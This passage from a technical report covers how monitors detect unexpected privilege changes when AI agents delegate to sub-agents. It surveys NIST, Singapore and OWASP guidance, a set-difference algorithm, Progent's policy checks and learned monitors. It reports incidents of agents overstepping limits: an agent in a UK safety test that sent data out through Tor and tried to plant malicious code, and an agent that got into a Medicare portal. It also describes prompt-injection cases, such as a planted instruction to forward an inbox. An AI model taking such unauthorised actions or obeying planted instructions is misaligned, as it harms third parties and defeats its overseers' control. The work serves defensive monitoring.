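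SP 800-53 also requires an agency to keep audit records for a period that the agency sets (AU-11) and to protect them from unauthorised access, modification and deletion (AU-9). For high-impact systems, NIST's selection of controls adds cryptographic protection, which could take the form of a hash chain with an independently stored final hash.

### NIST's work on AI agents

NIST has begun to adapt its guidance to agents but has not yet set any requirements for them. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a system should handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization, and how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions.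 They also ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Monitoring delegation requires at least task-specific identities, because the monitor has to tell instances apart.

The proposed project would also track where prompts and other inputs came from, so that policies can take their origin into account. One possible use case is agents that develop and deploy software, which is close to the running example. However, the first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover D if D belonged to a company that O's firm had no reason to trust.

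*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order tells US agencies to use instead of AI.) The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, which would not create a legal duty.

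NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on those responses, criticises running agents under a developer's own account because this lets an agent impersonate the user and makes it harder to prove who performed an action. The AU-3 example shows the same weakness. The post recommends giving agents separate identities and credentials, with the credentials lasting no longer than the agents do. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry authorization details along a chain of callers and help narrow authority at each delegation.

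A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, proposes five overlays, each adapting SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. One is for multi-agent systems, but by October 2026 NIST had published an annotated outline only for predictive AI. An agency that wants to apply AC-6(9) or AC-2(4) to sub-agents therefore has to interpret those controls itself.

### Guidance from Singapore and OWASP

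Singapore's guidance comes closest to recommending a delegation record. The government launched it in January 2026 as advice to organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and version 1.5 followed in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also recommends that organisations record the capacity in which an agent acts, such as independently or for a named user.

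Under the framework, a person should not normally give an agent more authority than the person has, and the organisation should record the delegation clearly. In the running example, this guidance covers event 1, when the user starts O, but does not clearly extend to events 2 and 3, where one agent passes authority to another. Under the framework, authority should also generally be non-transferable. On a strict reading, T could not pass on even its read permission, and D would need a grant from the user or another authorised source.

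IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle recursive delegation well, where agents start several sub-agents. It suggests asking outside suppliers of agents for separate identity tokens and for logs of tool calls and access history. O's firm could write both requirements into its contract with T's company.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can avoid part of the problem. Dayos, which automates business software, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent resolves simple, reversible requests such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample of its recorded reasoning every two weeks. The agent does not handle production deployments or permission changes. Under that policy, any deployment by D would be a violation, so a monitor would not need to look for an approval.

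The open-source security community OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks, in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. According to *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped*, a summary by the security vendor Astrix Security, the third entry covers attackers who exploit inherited or stored credentials, delegated permissions, or trust between agents. An attack that used D's excess fetch permission or the stray deploy credential would fall under this entry. The list is final, and developers can use it to decide which events to record, but it is voluntary and creates no duty to record them.

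### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | Status | Delegation record | Privilege-change record | Retention | Protection against alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but some changes may count as relevant events | At least six months | Not mentioned in these articles |
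| NIST SP 800-53 | Final; mandatory for US federal agencies, otherwise voluntary | Not mentioned, but an agency can add the fields | Yes, for changes to accounts and the use of privileged functions | Yes, for a period the agency sets | Yes |
| NIST's agent identity project | Draft concept paper | No requirement; the paper asks how to handle delegation | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement; the paper asks about tamper-proof logs |
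| NIST's multi-agent overlay | Proposed | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Final draft and enquiry draft in June 2026; voluntary | Not named in the published scope | Not named in the published scope | Not named in the published scope | Not named in the published scope |
| Singapore's framework | Version 1.5; voluntary | Recommended when a person delegates to an agent | Nothing binding; recommends explicit steps for raising permissions | Nothing binding | Nothing binding |
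| OWASP's Top 10 | Final; voluntary | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding |

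## Detecting an unexpected privilege change

A monitor can detect unexpected privilege changes, including failed revocations, by keeping two sets of permissions for each agent instance. The expected set follows from the recorded grants, approvals and revocations. The shown set contains what the instance's actions, credentials and settings prove it can do. The monitor subtracts the expected set from the shown set:

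*unexpected*(*x*, *t*) = *shown*(*x*, *t*) − *expected*(*x*, *t*)

Here *x* is the instance and *t* is the time. A failed revocation leaves a difference, as an unauthorized gain does, because the revocation order removes the permission from the expected set but the instance still shows it.

### The difference algorithm

The monitor updates the expected set as records arrive and compares the two sets whenever an event shows a permission:

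```
when parent p starts x with grant g:
    expected[x] = g ∩ expected[p]
    compare(x, g)

when someone approves permission q for x:
    if the approver may give q: add q to expected[x]

when an approval of q ends, or someone revokes q from x:
    remove q from expected[x] and from every instance below x

when x acts, uses a credential or receives new settings:
    compare(x, the permissions this event shows)

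compare(x, shown):
    extra = shown − expected[x]
    if extra is not empty: report x, extra and the event
```

For the first agent, *p* is the user, whose expected set contains the permissions that both the user and the operator allow. A full version would keep a separate entry for each grant and approval, since an instance may hold the same permission from two sources and lose only one of those sources.

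In the running example, suppose the user may give O all four of its permissions. The table omits the two returns because they show no permissions.

| Event | Expected set | Shown by the event | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User starts O | {read, write, test, fetch} | {read, write, test, fetch} | none |
| 2. O starts T | {read, test} | {read, test} | none |
| 3. T starts D | {read} | {read, fetch} | {fetch} |
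| 4. D uses the deploy credential | {read} | {deploy} | {deploy} |
| 7. O writes to the repository | {read, write, test, fetch} | {write} | none |

The monitor reports event 3 before D has downloaded anything. If the user had approved one deployment by D, the expected set at event 4 would be {read, deploy} and the monitor would report nothing. O holds the write permission at event 7, so the monitor finds no difference there even if O is following an instruction planted in D's report. Detecting that write requires a rule about information flow.

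The three sources for the shown set have different weaknesses. A successful action proves that an instance had a permission, but only after the instance uses it. A credential reveals more because its issuer can list everything the key allows. If deploy-key-3 can also delete old releases, the monitor should add that permission to D's shown set as soon as D uses the key. Settings reveal permissions before they are used but can omit what an agent can do through a shell. The shown set is therefore usually smaller than the instance's effective authority, and an empty difference doesn't rule out an unused permission that nobody granted.

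### Five kinds of unexpected change

| Kind | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widening at delegation | The child's grant contains a permission outside the parent's expected set | T gives D the fetch permission |
| Widening during a task | An instance's tools or settings expand without a matching approval | D switches the session from ask to bypass mode |
| Ungranted credential | An instance uses a key that nobody issued to it | D deploys with deploy-key-3 |
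| Failed revocation | A permission still works after the revocation should have taken effect | The user cancels the task, but D can still download files |
| Mode not restored | The mode at a return differs from the mode at the matching call, and no user changed it | D returns, and T continues in bypass mode |

The easiest privilege change to detect is a parent agent giving a child broader privileges than its own, because the two grants can be compared before the child acts. Detecting a credential that the agent was never granted often requires the issuer's records as well as the harness's, since the harness may record only a shell command.

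Failed revocations are harder to detect. If D makes no downloads after the user's order, the revocation may have worked, or D may have had nothing to download. The harness can find out by using the revoked credential to request something harmless, such as the account's name, and checking that the service refuses. The monitor also has to allow for known delays. If tokens last five minutes, it should expect that D might still use one two minutes after the order, but use after six minutes means the revocation failed.

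When D leaves bypass mode on, T gains permissions without doing anything. If the alert named only T, an investigator would look at the wrong agent, so the alert should also identify the event that changed the mode. The monitor can then combine this alert with the earlier one about D's switch, since both have the same cause.

### Comparing policies instead of lists

Subtraction is simple when permissions are names on a list. To find that {read, fetch} exceeds {read, test}, a program looks up each name. But many policies set conditions on a tool's arguments, and one such rule can cover infinitely many calls. Suppose D's download tool takes a host and a maximum file size in megabytes, and D has this policy:

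```
current:     allow fetch if host = "registry" and size ≤ 50
proposal A:  allow fetch if host = "registry" and size ≤ 20
proposal B:  allow fetch if size ≤ 20
```

Proposal A only removes permissions. Proposal B has the same lower size limit, but it lets D download from any host. Counting the rules would not reveal this, because each policy has one rule. Policies can also contain rules that forbid calls, so deleting a line may expand what the agent can do.

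Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, handle this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Their system, Progent, checks each tool call against a policy. A matching forbid rule overrides any allow rule, and Progent blocks calls that match no rule. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

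*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update is an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions. To test an update, the solver looks for a tool and arguments *v* that satisfy

Φ_*P*′(*v*) ∧ ¬Φ_*P*(*v*)

where Φ_*P*(*v*) means that at least one allow rule in *P* matches the call and no forbid rule does. If no such call exists, the update is a narrowing. For proposal B, the solver could return the host "elsewhere" and a size of 10. A harness could show this call to the reviewer as an example of what the update would newly allow. If the solver runs out of time, the harness should treat the update as an expansion.

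Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request. After each tool call, the model decides, without access to the call's result, whether the policy needs an update. If it does, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions and sends changes that expand them to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting that accepts or denies all expansions.

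In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by e-mail. The list asks for a summary of recent e-mails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy must expand to allow reading e-mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the policy to that one recipient without asking for approval. One of the e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this misleads the model into proposing a policy update that allows sending e-mail, the solver classifies the update as an expansion and the approver can refuse it. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

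#### Progent's results

The paper first appeared in April 2025. Its main tests used gpt-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another collection of prompt injection attacks. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver's verdicts blocked nothing. The improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so few needed review. The result with human review assumes that the reviewer decides well, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who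 approves the wrong expansion can undo the protection.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent relies on a model to ignore malicious instructions in tool results, and that an update could therefore relax the policy. The objection seems to concern an earlier version of Progent. In the current version, such an update cannot take effect unnoticed if someone reviews policy expansions, but the objection still applies if Progent approves them automatically.

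In another test, on a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, Progent stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A single policy covered the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user. The test therefore doesn't show whether Progent would catch T giving D a permission that T lacks. Progent can also give each agent its own policy, and a harness could then use the solver to compare a child's policy with its parent's before the child starts.

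### Fixed rules, learned models and language-model monitors

The difference algorithm and Progent's solver both apply fixed rules. They always give the same result for the same records and can identify exactly which permission was unexpected. Their errors come mostly from missing rules or missing records, such as the approvals absent from the logs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed.

A learned monitor estimates how likely a violation is from earlier runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe each moment of a run by a short list of true-or-false facts and count how often one combination follows another. They estimate the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

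(*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number of all moves from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. Adding 1 gives possible moves that never occurred in the recordings a small probability. At each step, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

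For delegation, the facts might include "bypass mode is on" and "D has read a file of credentials". If both often came before an ungranted deployment in past runs, the monitor could warn the harness before event 4, whereas the difference algorithm cannot warn until the credential is used. But Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and household tasks, not on permissions. In the driving tests, it predicted the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios.

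| Threshold | Safe driving runs flagged | Warning before a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds |

The safe runs covered only six scenarios, so the percentages are rough, but they still show that an earlier warning can bring many false alarms. In the household tests, stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.63 to 2.60 percent, but it also reduced task completion from 59.38 to 10.42 percent. Warning the agent at the same threshold instead left 14.07 percent of outcomes unsafe and 47.74 percent of tasks complete.

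Permission changes would be harder to learn because unauthorized ones are rare. Wang and colleagues trained on 30 runs per task, although a formal guarantee for the household tasks would have required between 530 and 100,000 runs. Thirty ordinary agent runs would probably contain no unauthorized change. The model also assumes that the future depends only on the current facts, so a developer would have to include any relevant history, such as an earlier revocation, in those facts.

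Language-model monitors can read requests and reports and judge whether an action fits its stated purpose, even when no rule covers it. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested them on 50 tasks and found that they distinguished malicious from harmless intent with up to 86 percent accuracy. Monitors that judge subtasks separately can miss harm that is visible only when the subtasks are seen together. Combining several monitors did not reliably improve the results. These results date from 2025 and concern intent, so they are only a rough guide to how current models would judge privilege changes. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would flag ordinary work.

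| Approach | Main strength | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Exact, repeatable results with a reason for each alert | 0% false alarms in Shah and Kathrotia's controlled test with complete records; 29.3% in Kekatos and colleagues' replayed logs |
| Learned model (ProbGuard) | Can warn before a violation | 0 to 100% false alarms in driving tests, depending on the threshold |
| Language-model monitor | Can judge purpose and free text | At least 14% of verdicts wrong in a 2025 test of intent |

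Fixed rules are the best basis for blocking a privilege change, because a grant either covers the change or doesn't. The other two approaches are more useful for choosing which permitted actions a person should review.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a monitor with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms when unauthorized changes are very rare. Suppose that agents make a million privilege changes, of which 10 are unauthorized. A monitor detects 95 percent of the unauthorized changes and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the authorized ones. On average, it raises

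0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct alarms

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%

An investigator would have to examine about 106 alarms to find one unauthorized change. A more sensitive monitor would barely help, because even if it caught every unauthorized change, it would raise 10 correct alarms instead of 9.5, along with the same 1,000 false ones.

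Matching each change to a recorded approval helps much more, because the monitor no longer has to judge most authorized changes. The table assumes that no unauthorized change matches an approval.

| Method | Unauthorized changes detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| Flag every unmatched change; records cover 99.9% of authorized changes | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
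| Flag every unmatched change; records cover 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Match first with 99.9% coverage, then apply the monitor to the rest | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |

With 99.9 percent coverage, matching alone raises as many false alarms as the monitor did. But each one comes from a missing record, which developers can fix, so the number should fall over time. The last row is probably optimistic, because it assumes the monitor is as accurate on unmatched changes as on the others, and unmatched changes may look unusual for harmless reasons. If the monitor flagged 10 percent of them, there would be 100 false alarms and the precision would drop to about 9 percent.

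An approval should count as a match only if it covers the same instance, permission, arguments and time, and no earlier action has used it up. It should also come from the harness's own records. Shah and Kathrotia describe a replay test in which a single planted line defeated a simple check of where information came from, in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this weakness.

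The assumed rate of 10 in a million is fairly close to one real count. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real organisations. That is about 21 incidents per million runs, although a run can contain many privilege changes and evaluations differ from ordinary use.

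The rate of unauthorized events can also be far higher. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity test. If the monitor in the example had the same error rates on whole runs, about 99 percent of its alarms in that test would have been correct. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the share of unauthorized events in the test data.

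### Detection times in two incidents

The agents in AISI's test had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July 2026, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

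However, the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI acknowledges that it did not monitor the test in real time, and that doing so might have exposed or stopped the agent earlier.

The second incident went unreported for much longer. On 18 June 2026 UTC (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, it e-mailed the government agency that runs the portal, and the agency's security team saw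 the message almost 36 hours later.

| Interval | AISI | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the first unsanctioned action to discovery | Up to about 3 days | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to the next step | About 1 hour to containment | At least 29 days until OpenAI notified the agency |
| From the first action to notification of the agency | Not applicable | 83 days |

Comparing AISI's one hour with Medicare's 83 days would exaggerate the difference, because one figure starts at discovery and the other at the first access. Discovery alone still seems to have taken much longer in the Medicare case. Searching billions of runs also makes the false-alarm problem larger. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, one billion harmless runs would produce a million alarms.

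Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems missed the agent's access to the portal. According to OpenAI's message to the agency, the agent got the server to follow instructions without using an account or a password. A check for credentials the agent hadn't been granted would therefore have found nothing, and the agent's settings might have shown only an ordinary web tool. To detect the privilege change, a monitor would have had to recognize from the requests or the server's records that the agent was reading internal files instead of public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

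### Responding to an alert

A harness can pause the agent, revoke its permissions or quarantine the text it returned. How far it should go depends on how reliable the alert is and how much harm the agent could do in the meantime.

**Pausing** an agent means that the harness holds its next tool call and those of every agent below it. A pause is easy to reverse, so it suits uncertain alerts. It does not stop a script that is already running, which the harness has to end separately. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a harness held outside actions in a buffer until it had checked them, which reduced irreversible mistakes. A buffer would give the harness time to stop a deployment, but only if the deployment request passes through the harness.

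**Revoking the subtree** means that the harness withdraws the permissions of the agent and of every agent it started, directly or indirectly. After event 3, the harness can withdraw D's grant and let T continue, though someone should find out why T tried to pass on a permission it lacked. After event 4, the issuer also has to cancel deploy-key-3, because the key still works for anyone who has a copy, and an investigator should check the cloud log for other uses of it. If D has finished and left bypass mode on, the harness should reset the mode, since there is no running instance of D to revoke.

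**Quarantining returned text.** The harness withholds the agent's report from its parent and stores it where only a reviewer can read it. If the alert comes before event 5, the harness can withhold D's report. After event 5, T has read the report, and after event 6, O may have read it too. The harness then has to restart those agents from a state saved before they received it, and examine any files or memory entries that D wrote.

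Deleting the report from the transcript may not remove its influence, because the server that runs the model can keep the results of earlier computation to save time. In tests cited by Shah and Kathrotia, results left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case, so a harness should do this whenever it restarts an agent after a quarantine.

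AISI responded more broadly. It ended the runs, disabled internal access to its most capable models, and later paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. After adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, it could resume most evaluation work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That was a reasonable response to a confirmed attack on real people. A company that reacted this way to every alarm from the monitor in the base-rate example would interrupt about 105 authorized changes for each unauthorized one. For such alarms, it should pause only the flagged action and check the records before revoking anything.

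### The lack of a benchmark for privilege changes

No established benchmark seems to measure how well monitors detect privilege changes. AgentDojo and ASB measure whether attacks succeed and whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents on Real World Tools* (2026) presents GrantBox, which examines how agents use the privileges that come with real tools. An agent can misuse a permission it has held from the start, so a good score on any of these tests does not show that a monitor would notice an agent gaining a privilege or keeping one that should have been revoked. Shah and Kathrotia's 240 runs come closer, because some contain sub-agents that exceed their permissions, but they built those runs to test their own record format.

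A suitable benchmark would include pairs of runs with the same actions but different authorization. For example, the user approves D's deployment in one run, and nobody approves it in the other. A monitor that flagged both would be reacting to the deployment, not to the missing approval. The benchmark would need such pairs for all five kinds of change, and enough harmless runs to measure very low false-alarm rates. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 3,000 independent authorized changes could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which is the rate that produced 1,000 false alarms in the example.
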